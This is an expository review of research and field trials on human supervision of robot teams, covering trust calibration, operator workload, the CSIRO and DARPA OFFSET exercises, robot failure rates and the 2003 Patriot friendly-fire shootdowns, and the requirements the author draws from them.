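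An operator who adds experience in the new terrain to the old record corrects the mistake slowly. The table assumes that the team completes exactly 60% of its searches in smoke.

| Searches in smoke | Estimate from the combined record | Estimate from the smoke record alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Separate records work better here, but they contain little data at first. After ten searches, the standard deviation of the smoke estimate is still about 0.14, so the operator should see how many searches the estimate is based on. Somebody must also decide what counts as new terrain. If smoke, darkness, rubble and every combination of them each need a separate record, most of the records will be almost empty.

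Real people don't update their trust as the model does. The model ignores the order of events, so a failure last year counts as much as one this morning. In the evacuation experiment, mistakes during the emergency had more effect than mistakes on the way to the room, which had little. People also differ in how they respond to good and bad performance. Williams and colleagues fitted a model that allows for this and classed about 59% of participants as responding in a roughly balanced way, 33% as quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8% as the opposite. These groups are tentative. In the fitted model for the distrustful group, better performance lowers trust, which is hard to believe.

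Williams and colleagues hope that robots will eventually estimate a supervisor's trust and guide it to an appropriate level. To do this, the robots would also need information about their own reliability in the current terrain, which the operator in the basement lacked.

Robots can also misapply past experience. Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx (2026), in *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory*, gave a virtual robot one routine from earlier human-robot teams, which was to pick up large rocks from the top of a pile and drop them to the right. Twenty students each worked online with this robot for eight rounds to free a buried victim. They succeeded in 41.3% of all rounds and 55% of first rounds, compared with 25.7% and zero in an earlier study whose robot began without a memory.

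Later rounds added a brown rock that the old routine did not account for and that could make rescue impossible if it was put in the wrong place. In rounds 7 and 8, success fell to 5% and 10%, compared with 24% and 25% without the memory, and the measured harm to the victim more than doubled. Kim and colleagues did not measure trust, and they compared their participants with an earlier group instead of assigning people to the two robots at random. Even so, the pattern shows how overtrust could develop. Someone who had watched the robot succeed in about two-thirds of the first four rounds would have had good reason to trust it just before it became dangerous.

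### What operators can foresee

To notice such a change in time, operators need some idea of what the robots will do next. *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi et al., 2024) tested this with ten Swedish professionals, nine of them trained drone pilots. Each supervised a simulated swarm over a video call for two missions of about ten minutes, one of which included a heat map of where the missing person was likely to be. The researchers froze the screen three times per mission to ask questions. Participants correctly answered 63% of the questions about what would happen next, 53% of those about what was on the screen and 47% of those about what it meant.

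Oddly, participants seemed to forecast better than they understood. On the heat map, eight out of ten knew what would happen next, but only two knew how many drones were flying over the mapped area. The wording of the questions may explain this. Several forecasting questions read "What will happen next in the application?", which an operator might answer by learning the sequence of screens without learning how the drones behave. A more useful question would be which drone will take over if another's battery fails.

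Ahlskog and colleagues report that the heat map increased trust, but only one of the 12 trust items changed significantly. If the heat map had no effect and the items were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant change. The participants' complaints are more useful. When a battery ran low, they wanted to choose between landing the drone and sending it home, but the system didn't allow it. Some thought four or five drones would be manageable.

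Operators may also trust a swarm appropriately without knowing which robot is at fault. In *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, Pang and Liu (2020) showed 50 online volunteers videos of six simulated drones, one with a failing motor. In an ordinary swarm of this type, each drone averages its own velocity with its neighbours', so one bad drone pulls the others off course. For example, if two drones fly straight and a third drifts sideways at 3 metres per second, averaging gives all three a drift of 1 metre per second. Pang and Liu's method gives less weight to drones that people trust less. If the faulty drone counts for a tenth as much as each of the others, the drift falls to 0.3 / 2.1, or about 0.14 metres per second.

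Participants appropriately trusted the swarm more when it flew better. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 1.94 for the uncorrected swarm and 3.83 for the corrected one when the drones moved between inspection areas, and 2.18 and 4.08 when they had to divert to a car accident. Participants said on average that spotting failed robots was fairly easy, but in the uncorrected videos only 11% and 17% identified the faulty drone directly. More of them, 51% and 41%, noticed the problem from the drones around the faulty one.

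The correction also made people less likely to report a fault, even though the drone with the failing motor was still in the swarm. Their higher trust may be justified for the current flight, but an operator would need to know about the motor before a longer one. The display should therefore show a fault even when the swarm has compensated for it.

How robots deliver such information also affects the operator's workload. Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, compared speech with flashing lights on a robotic hospital cart. They recruited 115 people, mainly healthcare workers, who practised resuscitating a child with the robotic cart, which helped them find supplies, or with an ordinary cart. Only 45 workload questionnaires came back. Speech required significantly less effort than the lights or the ordinary cart, and the type of cart accounted for about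 22% of the variation in effort ratings (partial eta squared 0.218). However, the overall test across all workload ratings was not significant, and the study did not measure trust.

This seems to conflict with the field trials by Li, Katsiuba and colleagues, in which firefighters found that a drone's audio gave them too much information. The results may differ because the hospital cart mostly spoke to answer a request, for instance by naming the right drawer. Five robots that all spoke without being asked could easily have the opposite effect.

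### Waiting before the next command

Even an operator with good information can give an order too early. Researchers who study single robots often assume that performance declines while the operator is busy elsewhere, and they call the time a robot can manage alone its neglect tolerance. With a swarm, leaving the robots alone for a while can improve performance, an effect called neglect benevolence.

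In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square with 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once. When the operator ordered a new direction, each robot misjudged it by a random amount. The robots then averaged their directions with those of their neighbours every two seconds until they agreed. Each new order brought the errors back, and frequent orders tended to break up the swarm.

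Each participant controlled the swarm under three conditions: no delay, a ten-second delay each way, and the same delay with a display of the robots' predicted positions.

| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction orders given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |

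Connectivity measures how well the robots are linked to their neighbours, and is zero if the swarm has split. With the delay, people had to wait to see the result of an order, so they gave fewer orders and the swarm held together better. But they also found fewer targets. The predictive display made up for most of this loss, and Walker and colleagues found no significant difference from the condition without a delay.

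Waiting can also save time overall. Suppose a swarm needs 60 seconds to take up a new formation if the operator gives the order immediately. If its current movement is bringing it closer to that formation, it might need only 40 seconds after a 10-second wait, for a total of 50. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that this effect, called neglect benevolence, exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to give the order. The proof doesn't automatically apply to a swarm with broken robots and lost radio links.

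Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that participants could learn to approximate this timing, and could do better with displays showing the quantities on which the robots were converging. This is more direct evidence than most that transparency helps people predict a swarm.

Software could suggest the timing instead, but people may not use it. Li, Nam and colleagues, in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, note that people almost always switch behaviours before the best time. They asked 21 participants to plan routes for ten simulated robots, and gave 11 of them software that chose the best behaviours for the durations they entered. On average, these 11 used it for only 25.3% of their plans. Planning by hand may have been sensible, because the software could take up to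 eight seconds to respond and sometimes seemed to ignore obvious obstacles, so the low use may not reflect distrust.

Operators also need to see when a swarm is splitting up. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), performance under remote control varied significantly with the swarm's behaviour, and the swarm split into smaller groups when its cohesion was low. The paper recommends showing the swarm's boundary, centre and heading, and suggests temporary direct control as one way to handle problems.

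In an emergency, such as when a drone swarm is about to drop water on a fire crew, the operator can't wait for the swarm to settle before stopping it. A requirement about the timing of orders should therefore have separate rules for stopping a swarm and redirecting it.

### Requiring calibrated trust

Most of these participants were students, members of the public or online volunteers. They spent about an hour or less with the robots, and nobody's life depended on the result. The operators in the CSIRO missions grew to trust their robots over time, and such short sessions could not have shown this. But a real mission rarely allows a fair comparison. Milivojevic and colleagues could link the drop in trust to the lost contact because they had arranged for only half of the participants to lose contact.

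The experiments are therefore better for comparing two designs than for predicting how a trained crew will perform. Firefighters would probably also send more messages when robots stop answering, but there is little reason to expect them to send 35. The difference between the evacuation simulations and the smoky corridor suggests that even the direction of an effect can change, so the most important results need repeating with real operators in realistic conditions.

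Safety requirements should specify calibrated trust rather than maximum trust. "Operators must rate their trust at 6 out of 7 or higher" would be easy to check, but a team could meet it by looking impressive while failing 40% of its searches. A better requirement would have operators estimate the team's chance of success before each search. Their average estimate would have to be within 0.1 of the actual success rate in every type of terrain listed for the team, a test that the operator who expected 0.86 in the basement would fail.

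The experiments should also test what operators do. For example, operators might have to take over in at least nine out of ten trials with a planted fault, and leave the robots alone in at least eight out of ten trials without one. An operator who always takes over, or never does, would fail this test. The right thresholds depend on how much harm a missed fault or an unnecessary takeover would cause.

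Such tests take many trials. If a team's true success rate is 0.6, the rate measured over 50 searches has a standard error of about 0.07, so even a tolerance of 0.1 is tight. Few rescue services could arrange 50 realistic searches in every type of terrain.

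## Field trials of robot teams under human command

In field trials, robots fall over, lose radio contact and get in each other's way, which rarely happens in laboratory simulations. But trials are expensive, so researchers can usually run only a few missions with a few operators. Two trials with unusually detailed published results, one with three or four robots and the other with about a hundred, grew out of DARPA programmes that ended in 2021.

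### The CSIRO missions

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, teams sent robots into tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces to find objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team scored a point for naming an object correctly and locating it to within five metres. In the final, each team could submit only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects, which discouraged guessing. The CSIRO team tied for the top score and came second on a tie-breaker.

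Robinson and colleagues wanted to know how much the human operator contributed to results like this. They began with recordings of four one-hour runs that CSIRO staged in Queensland caves after the pandemic forced DARPA to cancel its cave event. The team scored four points on every run, finding 16 of 44 objects overall. Ground robots detected 14 of these, and an operator found the other two by studying the map. Over the four hours, the operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes, mainly to send them to new parts of the cave. This raised the question of whether the robots needed an operator.

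The researchers then ran twelve 30-minute missions over three days at a CSIRO test site in Brisbane. They used fences, barrels and barriers to make a new course each day, and hid 16 objects in it. Two operators, who had each done about 100 earlier runs, worked from a cabin without seeing the course. Most missions used two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot robot, and missions 3 and 4 had a second Spot.

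Each operator did a human-led mission followed by an autonomous one on the same course, giving six pairs of missions. In the human-led missions, the operator could set waypoints, mark areas as priorities or drive a robot by hand. In the autonomous missions, the operator launched the robots and then only checked the objects they reported.

| Missions | Objects found by human-led team | Objects found by autonomous team |
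|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |

The published totals are 90 out of 96 for the human-led teams and 81 out of 96 for the autonomous ones. The autonomous column above adds up to 79 because it leaves out two objects that the operator confirmed after time ran out in mission 8. The published total appears to include them.

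Most of the difference comes from a single pair of missions, 5 and 6. In mission 6, one robot got through a narrow opening with a chair in it, but its software then failed to generate a task to explore the area beyond. The operator, who was not allowed to help, said afterwards that driving the robot a little past the chair or setting a couple of waypoints would probably have been enough. In mission 5, the operator could step in, and the team found twice as many objects.

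The other pairs were much closer, and three of the six were tied. If having an operator made no difference, the three untied pairs would all favour the same side one time in four. The missions are therefore weak evidence that an operator helps in general, but better evidence that an operator can rescue a team that has got stuck, because the researchers could see how that happened.

The human-led teams also covered more ground (17,714 square metres compared with 15,937), and their robots travelled farther (9.5 kilometres compared with 8.3). Their operators used directed autonomy for 70% of the mission time and full autonomy for 12%, and drove robots manually for about two minutes per mission.

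### Slower answers and harder work

Helping the robots left the operator less time to look at what they had found. In the human-led missions, the operator looked at the image an average of 1 minute 43 seconds after a robot detected an object, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds in the autonomous missions. The operator then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit the report, compared with 31 seconds in the autonomous missions.

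One delay was much longer than these averages. In mission 1, a robot detected the survivor mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the image until almost 11 minutes into the mission and submitted it three minutes later. In the autonomous mission that followed, the robots took more than four minutes to detect the same mannequin, but the operator submitted it before the eight-minute mark.

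The operators had little reason to hurry, because a late report scored as much as an early one. In a rescue, a delay of minutes could matter more than finding another backpack. A requirement for a rescue team could therefore limit the time between a robot detecting a possible survivor and a person looking at the image. The display could help by listing possible survivors first.

The operators also rated the human-led missions significantly more demanding, mentally and physically, with more time pressure and effort. One said that once you pick up the joystick to drive a robot, you can't do anything else.

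The order of the missions may explain some of these differences. The human-led mission always came first, so the operator had already seen the course and most of the objects when the autonomous mission began. This could partly explain the faster checking and lower workload. It probably didn't help the autonomous robots find more objects, since the operator couldn't steer them, and any wear from the first mission would have made them perform worse. Alternating the order would have controlled for both the operator's familiarity with the course and wear on the robots.

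### Did the operator make the robots safer?

Robinson and colleagues also report that the human-led missions were safer. A safety pilot with an emergency stop followed each robot, ready to halt it if it was about to damage itself or something else. The researchers counted two safety events in the human-led missions: a pilot stopped a robot on a steep ramp before it could fall, and another robot fell into a ditch. They counted three in the autonomous missions, where one robot got caught on equipment, one fell over and one pulled at temporary fencing.

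The published rates are one event per 563 robot-minutes with an operator and one per 371 without, a reduction of 34%. Both seem to overstate the time between events by a factor of two. Each condition had five missions with three robots and one with four, which makes 19 robot runs of 30 minutes, or 570 robot-minutes. Subtracting the time robots spent stopped and dividing by the number of events gives about one event per 280 robot-minutes with an operator and one per 180 without. Dividing the robot time from all twelve missions by the events in only six of them gives the published figures.

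The correction barely changes the comparison, which can't show that either condition was safer. Three to two is the most even split possible with five events, so it is the most likely result if the operator had no effect on safety. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the human-led rate to the autonomous rate runs from about 1/18 to almost 6. The researchers would have needed about 200 missions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

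The result also depends on what counts as a safety event. In mission 8, a robot walked into a staging area that should have been closed off, and a pilot briefly stopped it. The researchers treated this as a fault in the course and left it out. One operator also remembered a pilot stopping a robot that came too close to charging equipment in mission 6, but the count omits this stop. Including both would make the split five events to two, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time.

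The safety pilots also changed how the operators worked. One operator said he didn't concentrate much on the robots' safety because he knew other people were watching them, and that he would have been more stressed without the pilots. Nobody will be walking behind the robots in a collapsed building, so the operator would have to monitor their safety as well or leave it to software.

### Trust after watching the robots work

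The two operators said in interviews that watching the autonomous missions had increased their trust in the robots. After one mission, an operator admitted he had wrongly expected the robots' routes to leave too little time to cover the course. Both expected to intervene less in future. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who lacked confidence in the autonomy had taken control and damaged robots by rolling them over.

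Even when the operators trusted the robots more, they could not always tell why a robot had chosen a route or kept returning to a large open area it had already explored. One operator could tell that a robot had a motor fault only by noticing that it wasn't moving. Another said he had intervened more often on one day partly because he was in a worse mood.

A good result can be misleading. On the third course, one operator thought that a Spot robot would almost certainly have fallen in the playground, but it never went in during the autonomous mission. He called this lucky and said he would think more of the robots if he knew that Spot had sensed the danger, but he had no way to tell. A display that gave the reason for each route would have let him decide whether to trust the robot near another playground.

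The operators suggested showing autonomous missions to new operators to build their confidence. This could work well if the new operators saw a fair selection. Someone who had watched only mission 12, in which the robots found everything, would have a very different idea of the robots from someone who had watched only mission 6. To develop calibrated trust, new operators would need to see both missions and learn why the results differed.

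### One commander and a hundred vehicles

DARPA's OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested much larger teams in mock towns that the US Army uses for training. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

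The swarm consisted of small drones and ground vehicles that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. Printed tags around the town represented clues, civilians, explosives and enemy fighters. Some tags could disable a vehicle by radio until a "medic" revived it.

One person, the swarm commander, controlled the vehicles from a room with no view of the town. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the vehicles in a three-dimensional model of the town. Before the mission, the team prepared a plan of tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, and grouped them into phases. The commander could start part of the plan with a single signal.

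A program called the dispatcher then turned each tactic into orders. For a building survey, it picked nearby drones with the right cameras, and each drone planned its own route. Drones could also swap places when a battery ran low. The commander could add a tactic by pointing at a building, and could choose the vehicles or leave that to the dispatcher.

On 16 November, the commander sent out the first wave with eight of these tactics. Of the 91 real vehicles available, 74 went out in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team later added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the shift. On that day, "100 robots" therefore meant the total used over a shift, including simulated ones, not 100 real machines moving at the same time. The largest shift had 140 real vehicles in the launch area, but two commanders shared the work.

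The commander also had help from other people, who watched for danger in the field, changed batteries, ran the dispatcher and told the commander which tactics to issue. A fire service with one trained operator and a van full of drones could not copy this arrangement.

### When the commander was overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while other sensors recorded speech and background noise. Neural networks used these measurements to estimate the mental, physical, speech and listening parts of the workload. The researchers added an estimate for visual work and combined all five parts into a score from 0 to 100. They classed scores of 60 or more as overload.

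Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in overload. The paper gives this as 3.2%, but 377 divided by 12,181 is 3.1%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

The commanders were overloaded fairly often, but usually for a short time. The 377 estimates add up to about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours, spread across eight of the twelve recorded shifts. Both the low percentage and the abstract's description of workload crossing the overload threshold "frequently" are therefore fair.

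An average over 17 hours also does not show when the overload happened. On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and 16.2% of the estimates from that period were in overload. After they left, the share fell to 4.7%. Commanders normally waited for vehicles that had blocked each other to clear the blockage on their own. With visitors watching, this commander intervened early to get the swarm moving, which created more work. Participants in the laboratory experiments on neglect benevolence also tended to give orders too soon.

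The longest unbroken period of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds on 17 November, when hardly any vehicles were moving. The mobile network that connected the swarm kept failing, and the commander was trying to issue orders while the team restarted the system. Later in that shift, one model of drone began falling out of the sky, probably because of strong winds. Position data was not reaching the commander's display, so the commander could not order those drones to return until the data came back. A limit on the number of robots per operator would not have prevented either problem.

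One commander described another shift in which the position data was at least half a minute old. The team kept giving orders, and the commander later said, "We were flying blind." Another time, the dispatcher was assigning real and simulated drones to the same tactics. The commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that launching a real drone by mistake could endanger the safety crew. The workload estimates alone would not show how dangerous that task was.

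### How far to trust the workload estimates

The largest gap in the measurements was the commanders' visual workload. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they used an average value from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. A commander searching a crowded display for one missing drone therefore got the same visual score as one with nothing to look at. One commander considered visual work the largest part of the job, so the estimates may have missed some periods of overload.

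The noise meter also failed during every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the available readings. They had little or no speech data for several shifts. About a sixth of the estimates came from shifts in a hotel conference room, when the team used only simulated vehicles because of rain.

Other errors probably pushed the estimates up. Stress raises heart and breathing rates, which can inflate the method's estimates of physical workload. On 16 November, it recorded very high physical workload for a commander who wasn't moving enough to explain it. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 on a scale up to 100, while the estimates averaged 47, though the two scales are not directly comparable. The 3.1% figure could therefore be too high or too low, and the changes during a shift are more informative.

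The two commanders were also far from typical users. Both had been in the development team since 2017 and used the control software for three to eight hours a week. When the display failed to show a tactic on 17 November, the commander fixed the software during the mission. A soldier or firefighter would have had to continue without the tactic or call for help. The CSIRO operators also had extensive experience with their system, and at least one had helped to set up the missions.

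Using experts was reasonable because a beginner could have crashed expensive robots or hurt someone. But because both studies relied on experts, they show what a person can do with years of practice, not how much training a new operator would need or how many would reach this level.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that one person can control four to eight partly autonomous robots. One of their operators thought four would be the limit for a half-hour mission on a course of that size. The OFFSET commanders had about 25 times as many vehicles, mainly because their job was different.

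A CSIRO operator had to decide whether each image from the robots really showed a rope or a helmet. The OFFSET vehicles looked for printed tags that software could read easily, so the commander seldom had to judge an image. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor and the connection was often too weak. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could increase the commander's workload.

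In a search for survivors, the operator's workload would almost certainly grow with the number of robots. Suppose each robot sends one doubtful image every ten minutes, and each image takes 15 seconds to check. With four robots, the operator spends six seconds of every minute checking images. With 100 robots, ten images arrive every minute and take two and a half minutes to check. Giving orders to whole groups doesn't reduce this work, because the number of images still grows with the number of robots.

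The commanders also said that their work became much harder when they could not rely on the dispatcher and had to choose vehicles one by one. One described feeling "red lined." If the software fails, commanders may be unable to manage a swarm they could otherwise handle.

A second operator may help less than expected. When the two OFFSET commanders divided the town between them, one found the work easier. The other found it harder, because they had to discuss possible conflicts and work out whose orders had caused something near the boundary. The researchers recorded workload in that shift only for the commander who found it easier.

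A requirement that only limits the number of robots per operator, for example to 50, would therefore be unsafe. It should also state the conditions under which the limit applies, such as working automatic assignment and position data no more than ten seconds old. If the data is older, the system could block further launches and have the robots already out finish their current task or return. The limits would have to come from tests with ordinary operators, including tests in which the network fails.

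### Military trials in 2026

In a US Army live-fire exercise at Grafenwöhr, Germany, on 12 November 2026, a drone dropped smoke for cover, and an uncrewed ground vehicle then launched a group of drones to carry out an autonomous strike, according to 商傳媒's *美軍在德國實彈驗證無人載具 無人車發射蜂群無人機打擊* (2026). Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026) reports that the drones hit their target.

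Other trials that year covered many more kinds of work. Nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tested more than 90 technologies in the Mojave Desert in July, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. *Bradley Fighting Vehicle Lugging Load Of Swarming Ground Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an armoured vehicle that carries a swarm of small ground robots for scouting and attack. At an exercise in December 2025, the U.S. Department of War showed a large autonomous drone that released smaller ones.

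Soldiers and companies spent twelve days at Fort Bragg in August 2026 testing "autonomous and attritable mass", meaning large numbers of robots cheap enough to lose (Allums, 2026, *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*). They tried using robots to clear a path through obstacles, one of the most dangerous jobs for army engineers. The colonel in charge told reporters that the days of a soldier running forward with a grappling hook were over, according to Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026).

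The CSIRO researchers counted a robot's fall into a ditch as a safety event. An army that uses cheap robots and expects to lose some might not count it, and would care more about an armed drone leaving its area or attacking the wrong target. The army's failure rate could be compared with CSIRO's only if both used the same definition of a safety event.

Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, reports that an anti-drone turret at Fort Bragg needed a person's authorisation to fire. The account of Grafenwöhr by 商傳媒 gives less information about safety measures. It describes how the robots keep soldiers at a safe distance from enemy fire, but does not report who approved the strike, whether anyone could have stopped the drones after launch, or what the drones would have done if they had lost contact. It also gives no number of drones, failed launches or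 interventions. The Army may well have had strict rules for all of this, but the article does not describe them.

The Grafenwöhr trial had one advantage over the DARPA trials in that not all its operators were developers. Soldiers from an airborne brigade operated some of the equipment and gave the engineers feedback. Results from soldiers like these would help show how far the CSIRO and OFFSET findings apply to ordinary users.

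More chances to collect such results may come soon. Oliverio reports that the Army chose four companies in July to build robots for clearing obstacles and minefields, with an assessment planned for early 2027. The Army also wants to give priority to buying and fielding several kinds of autonomous system by the 2028 financial year. If it published the robot-hours, the emergency stops and the reason for each stop, outsiders could check its safety claims, as they can with CSIRO's tables.

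## Accidents and real deployments that led to new requirements

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, rescuers sent small, remotely driven robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center. This let researchers record how robots fail in a real emergency, which few studies have done. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of uncrewed ground vehicles used for search and rescue or by the military. Only the World Trade Center study covered a real crisis, and that study was short. Another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests.

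### How often robots break down

Carlson's 2004 thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, supervised by the rescue-robot researcher Robin Murphy, classified 44 failures from 13 studies. Robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours before failing, depending on what counted as a failure. The most common sources of physical failure were the control system and the effectors (the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings). Radios often lacked range and bandwidth in built-up areas. Human errors were more often slips, such as pressing the wrong button, than decisions to take the wrong action. This suggests that better controls would help at least as much as more training.

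These failure rates matter more for a team than for a single robot. If robots fail independently and at a constant rate, the chance that at least one of *n* robots fails during a mission of *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*nt*/*M*),

where *M* is the mean time between failures. For a one-hour mission, Carlson's range gives these results:

| Robots in the team | Chance of a failure if *M* is 20 hours | Chance of a failure if *M* is 6 hours |
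|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 5 | 22% | 57% |
| 20 | 63% | 96% |

Robots have probably become more reliable since 2004, but large teams cancel out much of the gain. If 100 robots each averaged 500 hours between failures, one would still fail about every five hours.

About two-thirds of the failures in part of Carlson's data were repairable in the field, but that is little help in a collapsed building, where nobody can reach the robot. In one of the studies, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until someone repaired the robot.

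*Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) argued that robots needed guaranteed reliability before anyone used them for hazardous work such as clearing mines, but no manufacturer could have guaranteed that for robots that failed every 6 to 20 hours. A more realistic requirement would specify what the rest of the team does when a robot fails. For example, the team might have to reassign the failed robot's rooms within a minute and show the operator which rooms are still unsearched.

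A robot team can report a failure to its operator only if the robot or a teammate detects it. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) called for vehicles that monitor themselves and send fault information to people elsewhere, but added that developers were not working on this at the time. Two decades later, a CSIRO operator still had to infer a motor fault from a robot's lack of movement, so the requirement had not become universal.

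### The tunnel trials

Similar breakdowns led a European project to write a requirement about explanations. In *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues describe three rounds of trials in 2011 with German and Italian fire services. In January, users at a training centre in Dortmund drove a robot by hand through a mock tunnel accident. The researchers had to cut short two of the three 15-minute runs with their main robot. Problems that month included lost signals, weak batteries and the cold. Users spent about half their time navigating.

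In July, the team practised with a ground robot and a drone in several settings, including a mock fire in a residential building. Loosely defined roles did little harm when things were calm, but under pressure people received orders from several teammates at once and lost track of what the others knew. Kruijff and colleagues concluded that everyone needed strict rules from the start of a mission. They applied this requirement in their next trial by giving each person a clear role.

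For a December trial, researchers gave the ground robot more autonomy so that its operator would have more time to look around. They staged a car accident in a real tunnel at an Italian fire service training area, with wrecked vehicles, debris and artificial smoke. *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams* (Kruijff, 2012) reports that seven people took turns operating the robot from a command post, alongside a mission commander, while a drone pilot stood near the tunnel.

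All the operators began by giving the robot destinations and letting it find its own way. They took back control about five metres into the tunnel, where the route became harder and there was more to see. Some gave it small orders such as "go left", and others drove it by hand. The robot had too often stopped or failed to carry out an order without adequately explaining why. Kruijff concluded that this lack of transparency had made people less willing to accept the robot's autonomous behaviour. Operators are unlikely to delegate even to a capable robot if they don't know what to expect from it.

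This is plausible, but the trial can't separate the effect of the missing explanations from the effect of the failures themselves. The robot's autonomous navigation was slow and sometimes failed, so operators may have been right to take over. Kruijff and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could have been technical and that it was too early for firm conclusions. Poor speech recognition is an unlikely cause, because a hidden person was interpreting the operators' spoken orders. A better test would expose two groups of operators to the same failures and explain the reasons to only one group.

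Good explanations might not make people use autonomy more. If the robot had reported that a gap was too narrow, the operator might have taken over sooner. This would still be an improvement, because the operator would know that the problem was limited to that gap and could return control to the robot once it was through.

This led to the requirement that a robot tell its operator what it is doing and why, and especially why it can't do something. Kruijff also proposed specifying the limits of each role in a team and who needs to know when that role fails. He and his colleagues presented these ideas as future work. The CSIRO operators later faced the same lack of explanations, and the police study by Zhou and colleagues produced a similar requirement in 2026.

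### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence units shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado, killing three people, according to a U.S. Army statement. Patriot was a network of automated weapons under human supervision, not a robot team, and its units did not divide a mission among themselves as the CSIRO robots did. But its crews depended on software to identify targets and had little time to check the result. The operator of an armed robot team could easily be in the same position.

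A Patriot unit's computers classify what its radar detects and show the results to the crew as icons on a screen (MIT Technology Review). The system also sends a coded signal asking aircraft to identify themselves as friendly. The official review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that Patriot had classified one of the aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

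The board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses. The friend-or-foe signals worked very poorly, as they had in many training exercises. Units were poorly connected to other air-defence systems and sometimes to their own battalion headquarters, so a crew had little other information to check an icon against. Patriot was also largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

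That training made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people have no time to examine each target. In Iraq, though, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for tracking aircraft had atrophied. Like the operator whose robots had only searched dry car parks, the crews were relying on a system in conditions it did not suit.

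Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per flight or per engagement. Two friendly aircraft shot down in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which would have met a requirement of "no more than one friendly aircraft hit per 10,000 flights". But Patriot engaged only 11 targets, the two aircraft and nine missiles, so 18% of its targets were friendly, matching the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure. A requirement for an armed robot team should therefore also limit the share of its attacks that hit the wrong target, and state the number of friendly forces and civilians expected nearby.

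The board wanted the Pentagon to fix the friend-or-foe system, improve the exchange of data and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. But if crews had been required to approve every shot, they might have reacted too late to enemy missiles. As it was, the board judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

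An approval step would also do little good if the crew saw only the same wrong icon. The operator needs independent information to check the software's classification, such as a track from another radar or, for a ground robot, the camera image behind a "weapon detected" alert.

The Army adopted at least some of the lessons. Its December 2004 statement mentions changes to hardware, software and procedures. Outsiders can't easily tell how much control the crews gained, partly because the board's full report is classified. The board was puzzled that the friend-or-foe problem, which had appeared repeatedly in exercises, had never received enough support for a lasting fix. The accident revealed little new about the equipment, but it made the problem much harder to ignore.

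### Drone boats that stopped, started and collided

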